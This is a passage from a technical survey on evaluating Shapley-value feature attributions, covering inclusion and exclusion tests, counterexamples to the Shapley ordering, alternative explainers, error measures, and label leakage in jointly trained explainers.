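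The Shapley order still has the best exclusion score in this example, and the largest difference between inclusion and exclusion, at 2.5. With three features, the Shapley order always has the largest difference. Let w(i) be the output with only feature i minus the output with only the other two. The inclusion sum minus the exclusion sum is then w(first) − w(last). The Shapley value of feature i is half of w(i) plus the same constant for every feature, so sorting by Shapley value puts the largest w first and the smallest last, which maximizes the difference. With four or more features, another order can have a larger difference.

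### Results for house prices and particle collisions

Hama and colleagues compared six attribution methods on two neural networks, one trained on the Bangalore house prices (38 columns) and one on the CERN data (16 columns). For each of 391 houses and 2,000 collisions, they chose a similar case with a very different prediction and used its values as replacements in the tests. The scores below are areas between the curve and a straight line joining its ends, measured so that higher is better on both tests. DeepSHAP is based on DeepLIFT.

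| Method | Houses, inclusion | Houses, exclusion | CERN, inclusion | CERN, exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 | 18.535 | 16.752 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.289 | 16.315 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 | 18.118 | 16.646 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.319 | 15.845 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.206 | 0.185 | 7.620 | 7.940 |
| Plain gradients | −0.093 | −0.098 | −1.310 | 0.226 |
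| Random order | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.380 | −0.268 |

The Shapley values for the CERN data are exact, because 16 features have only 65,536 subsets. For the housing data, KernelSHAP used 120,000 samples per explanation. KernelSHAP came first in three columns and practically tied for first in the fourth. On the CERN data, it also came first on both tests with two other choices of replacement values.

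The margins over Integrated Gradients are small, however. On CERN inclusion, the lead is 0.246, or about 1.3%. With a standard error of 0.025, this is unlikely to be due to chance, but Integrated Gradients is much faster. On house exclusion, the difference is 0.001, with a standard error of 0.003.

These results suggest that interactions don't usually ruin the Shapley order on tables like these, but they don't show how close it comes to the best possible order. Hama and colleagues did not include the best order in the comparison. They could have found it from the 65,536 outputs for each collision by working out the best way to reach every set of one feature, then every set of two, and so on.

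### Recovering the prediction instead of raising it

Yongchan Kwon and James Zou, who developed *WeightedSHAP*, argue that the Shapley order is suboptimal even in simple cases. They use a different measure, which is the sum of the recovery errors recorded as features are added in order of absolute score. The recovery error is the distance between the model's output and its prediction with all features, so a lower sum is better.

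With this measure, the Shapley order can fail with only two features. One of Kwon and Zou's models outputs 0.5x₁ + x₂, where each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. For the input (1, 0), the prediction is 0.5. When conditional averages replace missing features, knowing only the first feature gives the second an expected value of 0.6, so the output is 1.1. If only the second is known, the output is 0. The Shapley values are 0.8 and −0.3, so the first feature ranks first. But its output of 1.1 is 0.6 away from the prediction, while the second feature's output of 0 is only 0.5 away.

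The first feature would score better on an ordinary inclusion test, because 1.1 is higher than 0. Overshooting the prediction improves the score on an inclusion test of the output but counts as an error in recovery. This difference is why Kwon and Zou can find a two-feature counterexample although Hama and colleagues say none exists for the AUC. In Kwon and Zou's two-feature experiments, the Shapley order failed for a larger range of inputs when the correlation was stronger.

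WeightedSHAP, their proposed remedy, changes the weights in the Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is the average of d numbers: its average contribution when it is added first, second, and so on up to last. These numbers get equal weight because of the efficiency axiom, which isn't needed for ranking features. WeightedSHAP drops that axiom, tries 13 sets of weights and keeps the one with the lowest recovery error.

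Kwon and Zou tested this on a linear model with 100 features, each pair with a correlation of 0.6. The results are averages over 100 inputs:

| Scores | Recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution when added last | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The Shapley values had the lowest estimation error but the highest recovery error. This can happen even with a linear model, because the conditional average creates interactions between correlated features.

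WeightedSHAP can't have a higher recovery error than the Shapley value on the inputs used to choose the weights, since equal weights are one of the 13 options. Kwon and Zou report how long choosing the weights takes per input, which suggests that they chose weights separately for each input. If so, part of the gain comes from picking the best of 13 rankings after seeing their scores. This would lower the average error even if the rankings differed only by chance.

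Kwon and Zou's tests against true outcomes are better evidence, because they did not use that measure to choose the weights. On the airfoil dataset, the WeightedSHAP ranking reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with ten features, which the Shapley ranking never matched. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure for attributions and that other users may want to optimise something else.

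### Choosing image patches as a group

Redundancy is a common source of negative interactions. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, illustrate this with a game in which the features are numbers and the output is the sum of the distinct numbers present. If the numbers are 3, 3 and 1, the two 3s share the credit and get Shapley values of 1.5 each, while the 1 gets 1. Adding the numbers from highest to lowest Shapley value gives outputs of 3, 3 and 4, whereas the order 3, 1, 3 gives 3, 4 and 4, because the second 3 adds nothing.

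Their method, MoXI, avoids such repetition by choosing patches one at a time. It starts with an empty image, tries each remaining patch and keeps the one that raises the output most. For a set S of patches already chosen and a new patch b, the gain is

v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S) = ( v({b}) − v(none) ) + interaction of b with S

A patch that is valuable alone can therefore rank late if the patches already chosen provide the same information. Choosing the first eight of 196 patches takes 1,540 evaluations of the model. This greedy approach isn't guaranteed to find the best order. It can pass over two patches that raise the output only in combination, because adding either one alone doesn't raise it.

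Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a small vision transformer had classified correctly. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, so the researchers could leave patches out without filling the gaps. With about eight patches visible, or 4% of the image, the classifier was right for 90% of the images when MoXI chose the patches and 25% when they were chosen by Shapley value. It was right for 4% with attention rollout, which traces the transformer's attention weights through its layers, and 2% with GradCAM. MoXI often picked the object and some of the background, such as the sea around a duck.

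The gap between 90% and 25% is too large to dismiss, but it makes exact Shapley values look weaker than they are. Sumiyasu and colleagues estimated those values by random sampling with a sample size of 200, and estimation errors may have affected the first eight places in the ranking. MoXI also has an advantage in the overall comparison because it uses separate rankings for inclusion and exclusion, while the other methods use a single ranking for both.

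### Identical Shapley values, different best rankings

A Shapley ranking is the best ranking for a simplified version of the model, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. If we fit an additive function to the value function by least squares with KernelSHAP's weights, the features' fitted contributions come in the same order as their Shapley values. That order maximises the inclusion AUC for the additive function, but it may not do so for the original value function.

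Different games can have the same approximation. An additive game with contributions of 2.25, 1.25 and 1 has the same Shapley values as the counterexample by Hama and colleagues:

| Features present | Additive game | Game with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.25 | 3 |
| All | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The second game's output is 0.75 higher than the first's when exactly one of features 1 and 2 is present, and the same otherwise. Both games have the same Shapley values, because each of the two features gains 0.75 when it comes before the other and loses 0.75 when it comes after. But the best inclusion order is 1, 2, 3 for the first game and 1, 3, 2 for the second, so nobody could tell from the Shapley values alone which order is better.

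Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for three or more features. They divide all possible rankings into at least two groups and show that, for any of these groups, any game can be changed so that its best rankings all lie in that group while its Shapley values stay the same. This is possible because a game with d features consists of 2^d numbers but has only d Shapley values. With four or more features, each group contains a single ranking, so any ranking can be the best one for some game with the same Shapley values as the original.

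The theorem shows what can happen but not how often. It doesn't bound the size of the change, and a trained model may have much weaker interactions than the altered game.

Li and colleagues blame the linearity axiom, which lets people add up the Shapley values of separate games. They give two four-player games in which the Shapley order is the best possible for each game but the worst possible for the sum of the games. The inclusion sums below run from k = 1 to 4.

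| Game | Shapley values of players 1 to 4 | Shapley order | Inclusion sum | Best possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −5, −3.67, −0.33, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 5.25, 0.42, −2.42, −3.25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of the two | 0.25, −3.25, −2.75, −1.25 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30 | 0 |

The best order for the combined game is 4, 2, 1, 3. It also beats the Shapley order on inclusion minus exclusion, by 5 to −4, so the guarantee for three features does not extend to four. Sums like this matter in practice because many tree ensembles add up their trees' outputs, and adding the trees' Shapley values is a quick way to explain the whole ensemble. The totals are the correct Shapley values, but ranking features by them may give a poor order for the test. Li and colleagues found the example instantly by random search. Its outputs jump up and down with no pattern, though, and such outputs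 are probably less common in trained models.

Their alternative fits the additive function by raising each error's absolute value to a power p, such as 1.5, 5 or 10, instead of squaring it. High powers give more weight to the sets where the approximation is worst. These methods give up linearity and efficiency but keep other axioms, including equal scores for interchangeable features. Li and colleagues also tested the egalitarian least core, an existing nonlinear method that keeps efficiency.

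The experiment compared six nonlinear methods with 11 linear ones on gradient-boosted trees for 12 datasets, using 100 inputs per dataset. The linear methods were the Banzhaf value, which gives every set equal weight, and ten Beta Shapley values, which weight sets by size and include the ordinary Shapley value. All the linear scores were exact, so estimation error can't explain a poor result for them.

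The best nonlinear method beat the best linear one on 10 of the 12 datasets, though no single method was best on all of them. The largest relative gain was on a dataset of letter shapes, where the inclusion sum was 2.59 for the best nonlinear method and 1.85 for the best linear one. On the credit dataset, the sums were 3.38 and 3.37. Picking the best of six methods after the test favors the nonlinear methods, but p = 5 alone beat the best linear method on eight datasets.

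### Is this a fault of the Shapley value?

Kwon and Zou treat these failures as a weakness of the Shapley value and trace it to the efficiency axiom, while Li and colleagues also criticise linearity. But Hama and colleagues say that neither the Shapley value nor the AUC is wrong, because the two are defined and interpreted differently. They think each can reasonably serve as a proxy for the other. With 16 features, a feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of 32,768 changes in output, one for each possible set of the other features. An inclusion curve uses only one of those changes, the one from adding the feature to those ranked above it.

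The game with the numbers 3, 3 and 1 supports this view. Its best inclusion order is 3, 1, 3, but the two 3s are interchangeable. Any method that gives interchangeable features equal scores must rank the 3s next to each other, unless it gives all three features the same score and the tie-break happens to separate them. The nonlinear methods of Li and colleagues keep this equal-score axiom, so dropping linearity and efficiency is not enough to guarantee the best order. A method would also have to give the two 3s different scores, even though they contribute equally.

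The critics are right, however, that Shapley's axioms don't guarantee that the features with the top five Shapley values are the five that best account for a prediction, though people often read them that way. A direct search is better for finding a short list of features that preserves the prediction. The Shapley value is suited to dividing the prediction among the features, including those that duplicate each other.

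### Training an explainer on the test

Searching directly for a feature ranking that scores well on the tests can take little compute. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses beam search, which builds a ranking one feature at a time and keeps several of the most promising partial rankings at each step. It optimizes the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the text versions of the exclusion and inclusion tests. Keeping only one partial ranking beat LIME, the best of the ordinary explainers tested, and was more than ten times faster. Keeping 100 was still faster than LIME, although the scores improved little beyond ten. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts these tests as the definition of quality has no reason not to use the search itself as the explainer.

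Li, Yu and Low (2026) apply the same idea to decision trees in *TreeGrad-Ranker*. They look for a set S that maximises half the difference v(S) − v(all features except S), which rewards a high output from the chosen features and a low output from the rest. They prove that, with more than three features, for any linear attribution there are two sets for which the scores are, in the worst case, no better than chance at identifying which set does better on this objective.

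TreeGrad-Ranker works as follows:

1. Give every feature a probability of 0.5 of being present.
2. Calculate how quickly the objective would rise if each feature's probability increased.
3. Move the probabilities in the direction that raises the objective, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and score each feature by its average rate from step 2.

Stopping after one round gives the Banzhaf value. Li, Yu and Low used 100 rounds on nine datasets, with 200 inputs for each tree. For single decision trees, they report that their method had much better inclusion scores than the Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values, and competitive exclusion scores. They also found that the Beta Shapley value with the best inclusion score often did not have the best exclusion score. Even choosing the weights after seeing the scores may therefore not produce one ranking that scores best on both tests.

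For images, a network can learn to produce such rankings in a single pass, as Ra-NEM does. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a network called AHA on both tests. Like Ra-NEM, AHA needs a smooth substitute for all-or-nothing choices during training, so it uses a table of how strongly each image region holds each rank. Adding up each region's values for the first k ranks gives a soft mask, in which a region can be partly present. Training uses the classifier's response to these masks to adjust the network. Schinagl and colleagues report consistently better scores than earlier methods, and explanations that follow the outlines of objects more closely.

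Training an explainer on a test also requires safeguards. The explainer ranks whole regions instead of separate pixels, partly to prevent pixel-level shortcuts, and the size of the regions is varied so that the network doesn't adapt to one fixed grid. These safeguards suggest that an explainer can also learn the quirks of how the test removes features.

An explainer trained this way is faster and scores higher, but its numbers are less meaningful. Shapley values add up to the prediction, so a bank could say that a customer's age accounted for 0.2 of a probability of 0.9. AHA's training depends only on the order of its scores, and TreeGrad-Ranker's scores don't have to add up to the prediction. Methods without linearity also can't explain an ensemble by adding the explanations of its parts. An explainer that ranks features separately for inclusion and exclusion, as MoXI does, gives the user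 two answers to which features matter most.

As with Ra-NEM, the test score loses most of its value as independent evidence, so a tester needs a separate test that was not used to train the explainer. This is particularly important for AHA, which can optionally refine its explanation of each new image with a few more optimisation steps.

Direct optimisation is still useful for testing Shapley explainers, because a good search estimates the highest possible score. If exact Shapley values score 0.80 on a small problem where the best order scores 0.81, interactions hardly matter there. If the best order scores 0.95, another method could score much higher than the exact Shapley values without estimating them any better.

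## Does a high score mean the Shapley values were estimated well?

A high score does not necessarily mean the Shapley values were estimated well, because inclusion and exclusion tests use only the order of the features. An explainer can get the best possible score with badly wrong values. A tiny error can also lower the score if it swaps two features.

### Errors in size and errors in order

In the earlier four-feature example, the exact Shapley values of a, b, c and d are 3, 1.2, −1 and 0.5. Suppose an explainer returns 30, 2, 0 and 1 instead. The score for a is ten times too large, the score for c no longer shows that c counts against the prediction, and the total is 33 instead of 3.7. But the order is still a, b, d, c, so the inclusion AUC is still 0.875 and the exclusion AUC 0.125, the best possible results.

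Suppose instead that a adds 1.51 to the logit and b adds 1.49. The logit starts at −1.5, so a alone is just enough to restore the positive prediction and b alone is just short. An explainer that swaps the two values makes a total error of only 0.04, but its inclusion AUC falls from 0.875 to 0.625. The fall is this large because the AUC measures only whether the predicted class matches the original. If it used probabilities instead, it would fall by only about 0.001.

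The tests could not detect an error in FastSHAP's image experiments. For tabular data, Jethani and colleagues corrected FastSHAP's scores to satisfy efficiency by dividing any shortfall or excess equally among the features, and they proved that this brings the scores closer to the exact Shapley values. They omitted the correction for images and found that the explanations were still of high quality. But correcting the finished scores adds the same amount to every feature's score, so it cannot change the ranking or the AUCs.

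*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) gives an example of how much the ranking can leave out. It fits a linear model to the prices of 807 mobile phones and divides the importance among the features in three ways. The first uses the Shapley values of an explained-variance game, in which v(S) is the variance of the predictions when every feature outside S is fixed at a baseline value. The second averages absolute SHAP scores over many phones, and the third does the same with LIME scores.

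| | Explained variance | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | 0.466 | 0.425 | 0.382 |
| Storage | 0.300 | 0.259 | 0.280 |
| Battery | 0.163 | 0.172 | 0.170 |
| Main camera | 0.067 | 0.126 | 0.148 |
| Front camera | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Deletion score | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

The deletion score is the average change in the prediction as features are removed, so higher is better. Removing features in random order scored 0.666. All three methods rank the features identically and so get the same score, although the main camera's share is more than twice as large with LIME as with explained variance. The shares differ because the methods define importance differently, not because of estimation errors, but the test would have missed estimation errors of the same size.

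### Measuring the error directly

When the exact Shapley values are available, or estimates that have stopped changing, testers can compare an explainer's scores with them. Several measures are common:

- The L1 distance adds up the absolute errors. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so it gives more weight to large ones.
- Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of scores point in the same direction. It equals 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, so it ignores errors of overall scale.
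- Spearman correlation compares the features' ranks. Kendall correlation is the share of feature pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.
- Top-k overlap is the share of the true top k features that the explainer also puts in its top k.

The table applies them to the two explainers above.

| Measure | Large errors, right order | Tiny errors, two features swapped |
|---|---|---|
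| L1 distance | 29.3 | 0.04 |
| L2 distance | 27.0 | 0.03 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.8 |
| Kendall correlation | 1 | 0.67 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of inclusion AUC | 0 | 0.25 |

The second explainer is better on the first three measures and worse on all the others. A study that reports only rank correlations therefore misses the same errors that an inclusion test does.

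The two kinds of measure can disagree on real models too. Delbianco and Tohmé replaced the value function of a sales forecaster with simpler approximations and compared the resulting scores with the exact ones. They used the nucleolus, a different rule for dividing credit, but the comparison works the same way. One approximation had a lower maximum error than another (0.128 versus 0.184) but also a lower Spearman correlation (0.882 versus 0.914).

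For FastSHAP, Jethani and colleagues measured the distance to converged KernelSHAP values on four tables: census records, bank marketing, company bankruptcies and online news articles. They then counted how many model evaluations other estimators needed to get equally close. The results for census, bankruptcy and news were:

| Estimator | Evaluations needed to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
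| KernelSHAP with paired sets | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling with paired orders | 200–500 |

On the marketing data, the FastSHAP paper repeated the comparison using a surrogate, a marginal average and a fixed baseline as value functions. The other estimators needed at least 200 evaluations to match FastSHAP in every case, and sometimes nearly 1,000, so its advantage does not depend on one particular value function.

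These counts exclude the computation needed to train FastSHAP. They also show that its accuracy has a limit. Sampling estimators keep improving with more evaluations, while a trained network's estimates stay fixed, so someone who can run several thousand evaluations per row should get more accurate values from sampling.

In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) present ViaSHAP, a model that estimates its own Shapley values and adds them up to make its prediction. They compared these values with converged KernelSHAP values on 25 tabular datasets, using cosine similarity, Spearman correlation and R². They report that ViaSHAP's values were highly similar to the reference values, and significantly more similar than FastSHAP's values for the same models. Of the four ViaSHAP versions, a large conventional network ranked first on cosine similarity, while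 a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a separate function for each connection, ranked first on Spearman correlation.

ViaSHAP has an advantage over FastSHAP in this comparison because its training can change the model as well as the explanation, whereas FastSHAP explains a fixed model. ViaSHAP's training penalises any gap between the model's output for a set of features and the sum of their scores. The gap can be zero for every set only if the model has no interactions between features, so the penalty probably favours models that are easier to explain.

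For images, Alkhatib and colleagues used inclusion and exclusion tests on CIFAR-10 instead. ViaSHAP did better than FastSHAP, and they concluded that ViaSHAP's Shapley values were more accurate. The tests support only the narrower conclusion that its rankings were better at finding patches that preserve or destroy the prediction.

*BONES* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2024) is software for running such comparisons. It includes five tables with 6 to 23 columns, two image datasets, and both trained and sampling-based explainers. It calculates L1 and L2 distances and Kendall correlation for tables, and inclusion and exclusion AUCs for images. In the paper's example on Monks, a six-column table, the neural estimators did consistently better than the traditional ones in a comparison of L2 distance and running time.

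BONES also converts each distance into a performance score:

P = 1 − ( distance − smallest distance ) / ( largest distance − smallest distance )

The best explainer in a comparison always scores 1 and the worst 0, even if all of them are poor. Adding one very bad explainer raises the scores of those in between. The original distances are therefore more informative.

### Do accurate estimates get better test scores?

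The FastSHAP and ViaSHAP papers and the published BONES examples all measure estimation error on tables and AUCs on images, so none of them shows whether the explainer with the smaller error also gets the better AUC on the same data. Testers could easily check this on small tables, where exact Shapley values take little compute.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) compared estimated Shapley values with converged ones for images in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. Their explainer, ViT Shapley, applies FastSHAP's training method to vision transformers. They ran KernelSHAP to convergence on 100 Imagenette photographs, which took 30 minutes to two hours and roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million model evaluations per photograph. ViT Shapley's scores had a correlation of almost 0.8 with the converged values for the correct class, and almost 0.7 on average for the other nine classes.

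The table gives the areas under the probability curves. RISE, which does not estimate Shapley values, and a random ranking are there for comparison.

| Method | Inclusion, correct class | Exclusion, correct class | Inclusion, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converged KernelSHAP | 0.990 | 0.589 | 0.158 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.093 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.023 |
| Random | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.005 |

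The two orderings agree, since the converged values did better than ViT Shapley in all three columns. But this compares only two explainers, and one is the reference, whose error is zero by definition. The samples may also differ, because KernelSHAP's AUCs come from 100 images, while ViT Shapley's are identical to its results for 1,000 images elsewhere in the paper. Still, the exclusion gap of 0.102 is large compared with the reported margins of error, 0.053 and 0.014.

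The table also shows why a high AUC alone is weak evidence of accuracy. A random ranking gets an inclusion AUC of 0.951, compared with 0.985 for ViT Shapley. ViT Shapley achieved 87% of the converged values' improvement over a random ranking on inclusion and 72% on exclusion. For the other classes, where its estimates were less accurate, it achieved only 58% on inclusion.

KernelSHAP-S had the best inclusion AUC in FastSHAP's image tests, but its estimates may have been far from convergence. Jethani and colleagues ran it with the software's default settings, which took about 35 seconds per Imagenette photograph. Covert and colleagues needed at least half an hour per photograph to reach convergence with the same number of patches, though their networks and hardware were different. If KernelSHAP-S had not converged, noisy estimates were enough to get the best inclusion AUC.

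Small tables allow a cleaner comparison. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection*, calculated exact Shapley values for neural networks on three tables. They used them to compare five sampling estimators with their own method, SHEAR, which saves time by concentrating on the features that interact most strongly with the one it is scoring. They used four measures:

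- the L1 distance
- the accuracy of the ranking, with more weight on the top places
- the correlation between each feature's score and the effect of removing that feature alone
- the share of steps at which a feature, added in ranked order, raised the output at least as much as the next one did

All four measures ranked the six estimators in the same order. The last measure uses the steps of an inclusion curve but not the area under it, so this is indirect evidence that estimation accuracy and inclusion scores are correlated. The agreement is unsurprising because all six estimators were approaching the same exact values. As an estimator's error shrinks, its feature ranking, scores and test results usually move closer to those of the exact values.

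A higher score does not always mean more accurate Shapley estimates when the methods calculate different quantities. In the earlier experiment with 100 correlated features, WeightedSHAP had a larger estimation error than the Shapley values but less than half their recovery error. Test scores are therefore a better guide to estimation accuracy when all the methods use the same value function and exact Shapley values are known to score well on similar models.

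### Tests that use the size of the scores

Some tests check whether the scores predict how much the output changes. Sensitivity-n draws many random sets S of n features and calculates the correlation between two quantities:

the sum of the scores in S, and v(all) − v(all features except S)

In the four-feature example, exact Shapley values get a correlation of 1, because the features contribute separately to the logit. The scores 30, 2, 0 and 1 get 0.86, so this test detects an error that the AUCs miss. It would not detect an error that made every score ten times too large, since correlation ignores scale.

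The measure that Covert and colleagues call faithfulness is similar but combines sets of all sizes, which makes the results hard to interpret. For the correct class on Imagenette, ViT Shapley scored 0.711 and attention rollout 0.704, although attention rollout did worse than random on inclusion. For the other classes, ViT Shapley scored 0.672 and RISE −0.681, although RISE had the second-best inclusion AUC.

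This is probably because the number of removed patches dominates the correlation. Removing more patches usually lowers the probability of the correct class and raises those of the others. RISE's scores are all positive, so their sum over the removed patches also grows as more are removed. This produces a strong positive correlation for the correct class and a strong negative one for the others, even if the scores do little to identify which patches matter. Keeping n fixed avoids this problem.

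Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, propose two other measures. Soundness is the share of the attribution that goes to features that help the model predict correctly. To estimate it, they add features in batches, starting with the highest scores, and treat a batch as uninformative if it barely raises accuracy. Completeness measures whether the explanation found all the useful features. To test this, they remove every feature with a score above a threshold and record how far accuracy falls.

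In one experiment, two alterations to GradCAM's maps for ImageNet photographs hardly changed the order of the pixels but greatly changed their scores. The two altered versions had overlapping deletion curves but differed in soundness and completeness.

These measures add information about how an explanation distributes importance, but they don't measure Shapley estimation error. Their definitions assume that no score is negative. Soundness can also penalise exact Shapley values when features are redundant. If two features carry the same information, the Shapley value gives them equal credit, but the second doesn't raise accuracy once the first is present, so its score counts as misplaced.

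### Comparing errors without exact values

KernelSHAP's squared error offers a more direct check of estimation accuracy. If a tester draws sets S at random with KernelSHAP's weights, the loss for an explainer's scores is

L = average of ( v(S) − v(none) − sum of the scores in S )²

Interactions usually keep this loss above zero even for exact Shapley values. Let L* be the loss of the exact values. Covert and colleagues proved that, for scores that satisfy efficiency,

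average L2 distance ≤ √( 2H × (L − L*) ), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1)

They consider this bound unappealing as a measure of accuracy, partly because L* is unknown, but they recommend using the loss on new data to choose between trained explainers.

For a single input, the loss gives the squared L2 distance exactly, not just a bound on it. The distance squared is 2H × (L − L*). This is because the errors sum to zero when both sets of scores satisfy efficiency, and KernelSHAP's weights treat all features alike, so the extra loss depends only on the sum of the squared errors.

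The two-feature example from the start confirms this. The exact values, 0.35 and 0.55, have a loss of 0.0225. The bad estimates, 0.01 and 0.89, have a loss of 0.1381. With two features, H is 1, and twice the difference between the losses is 0.2312. Each estimate is wrong by 0.34, so the sum of the squared errors, 0.34² + 0.34², is also 0.2312.

L* is the same for every explainer of the same value function, so it cancels when a tester compares two explainers. For 196 patches, the difference between their squared L2 distances is about 11.7 times the difference between their losses. After correcting both sets of scores to satisfy efficiency, a tester could therefore compare FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S on full-sized images without exact Shapley values. The comparison would need enough random sets to keep sampling noise below the difference in loss. It would show which explainer was more accurate,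 but not how accurate either was, because that depends on L*.

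## Can an explanation score well by giving away the prediction?

An explanation can score well without containing any evidence if the choice of features reveals the class. Suppose one network, the selector, receives a whole photograph and keeps a single pixel. A second network, the predictor, uses only that pixel to classify the photograph as a dog or a cat. The selector keeps a blank pixel on the left for dogs and one on the right for cats. If a developer trains the two networks together, the predictor can learn this code and classify every photograph correctly. Inclusion accuracy is then 100%, although the blank pixels themselves contain no evidence about the animal.

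Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, use a similar example to define the problem. An explanation can carry information about the class through the values of the chosen features and through the fact that the explainer chose them. If e(x) is the set chosen for input x, the choice adds information when

P( class | values in S, e(x) = S ) ≠ P( class | values in S )

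for sets S that the explainer actually chooses. If half the photographs show dogs, a blank left-hand pixel gives a probability of 0.5 for "dog". Knowing that the selector chose that pixel raises the probability to 1. Researchers call this encoding or label leakage.

### Why joint training produces a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that L2X and INVASE, two explainers that train a selector and a predictor together, can encode the prediction in the choice of features. The training rewards accurate predictions from few features, but it doesn't require the predictor to use the features' values. The paper proves that the best solution never selects more than one feature per input if the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and each extra feature is penalized. In a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit,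 the position of one selected pixel can easily distinguish ten digits. Two pixels allow more than 300,000 combinations, enough to encode different levels of confidence as well.

Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan the useful test for predicting death. With a normal level, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant image, then leave troponin out of the explanation. The predictor can still infer whether the level was normal from which image it receives.

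To detect these codes, Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X, an evaluation model trained on randomly masked inputs. Random masks carry no information about the class, so the model can't learn the selector's code. The same paper introduced REAL-X, an explainer whose predictor also learns from random masks rather than the selector's choices. A control called BASE-X used REAL-X's optimisation method but trained the selector and predictor together. The table shows the accuracy on handwritten digits.

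| Explainer | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X selected one pixel per image. No single pixel's value can identify a digit 96% of the time, so the predictor must have been using the pixel's position. The EVAL-X result of 11.4% is about what a model would get by always predicting "1", the most common digit in the test set.

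The other drops are harder to interpret. Like the evaluation model in the FastSHAP tests, EVAL-X is trained on masks that almost always keep about half of the features, so its training includes almost no very small selections. The researchers also chose the smallest selections that kept each predictor's accuracy within 5% of a model using the complete image, which favours settings in which a code works well. On synthetic data with 11 features, they compared EVAL-X with 2,048 models, each trained on a different set of features. EVAL-X's scores were slightly too low but ranked the explainers in nearly the same order. This result is reassuring for small tables but less so for images with 784 pixels.

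They also tested the explainers on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. REAL-X did better than the others under EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the four explainers on 50 X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank (1.08), followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57).

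The radiologists and EVAL-X rank the same method first but put the other three in opposite orders. Those three methods' EVAL-X accuracies differ by only 2.3 percentage points on 300 test images, so the disagreement may be due to chance. The radiologists also judged whether a person could use the selected areas rather than whether the model used them.

### Leakage when the explainer knows the true class

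SHAP and similar methods explain an existing model, so no predictor learns to infer the label from which features they select. However, they produce a separate attribution for each class, so the tester has to choose which class to use. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, showed that if the tester chooses the true class, the feature ranking can reveal information about the label that the input doesn't contain.

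Their proof uses two features. The first, x₁, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second is always 0.5. The probability of class 1 is the average of the two. The explainer ranks x₁ first if it supports the true class and the constant first if it doesn't. For x₁ = 0.2, the results are:

| True class | Top feature | Probability of true class from top feature | Probability from both |
|---|---|---|---|
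| 1 | The constant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0 | x₁ | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Keeping only the top feature never lowers the probability of the true class, and often raises it by hiding evidence against that class. The average log-likelihood of the true class over all inputs is −0.650 with both features and −0.550 with only the top one, where higher is better. Exact Shapley values for the true class, calculated with the conditional average, rank the features the same way. An explainer that estimates Shapley values perfectly can therefore still leak the label.

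A subset that predicts the true label better than the complete input does is a warning sign of this problem. An explainer that uses the true label as well as the input can produce such a subset. The paper proves that an explainer that uses only the input can't do so on average if the evaluation model is ideal, because selecting parts of an input can't add information about the label.

The effect could mislead a reader. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge summary says the patient "denies chest pain". An explanation that omits "denies" might make the chance look like 80%.

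### SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL

Jethani and colleagues propose "distribution-aware" explainers, which look for features that reproduce the model's probabilities for all classes. SHAP-KL does this by changing the value function to

v(S) = −D( p(class | all features) ‖ p(class | features in S) )

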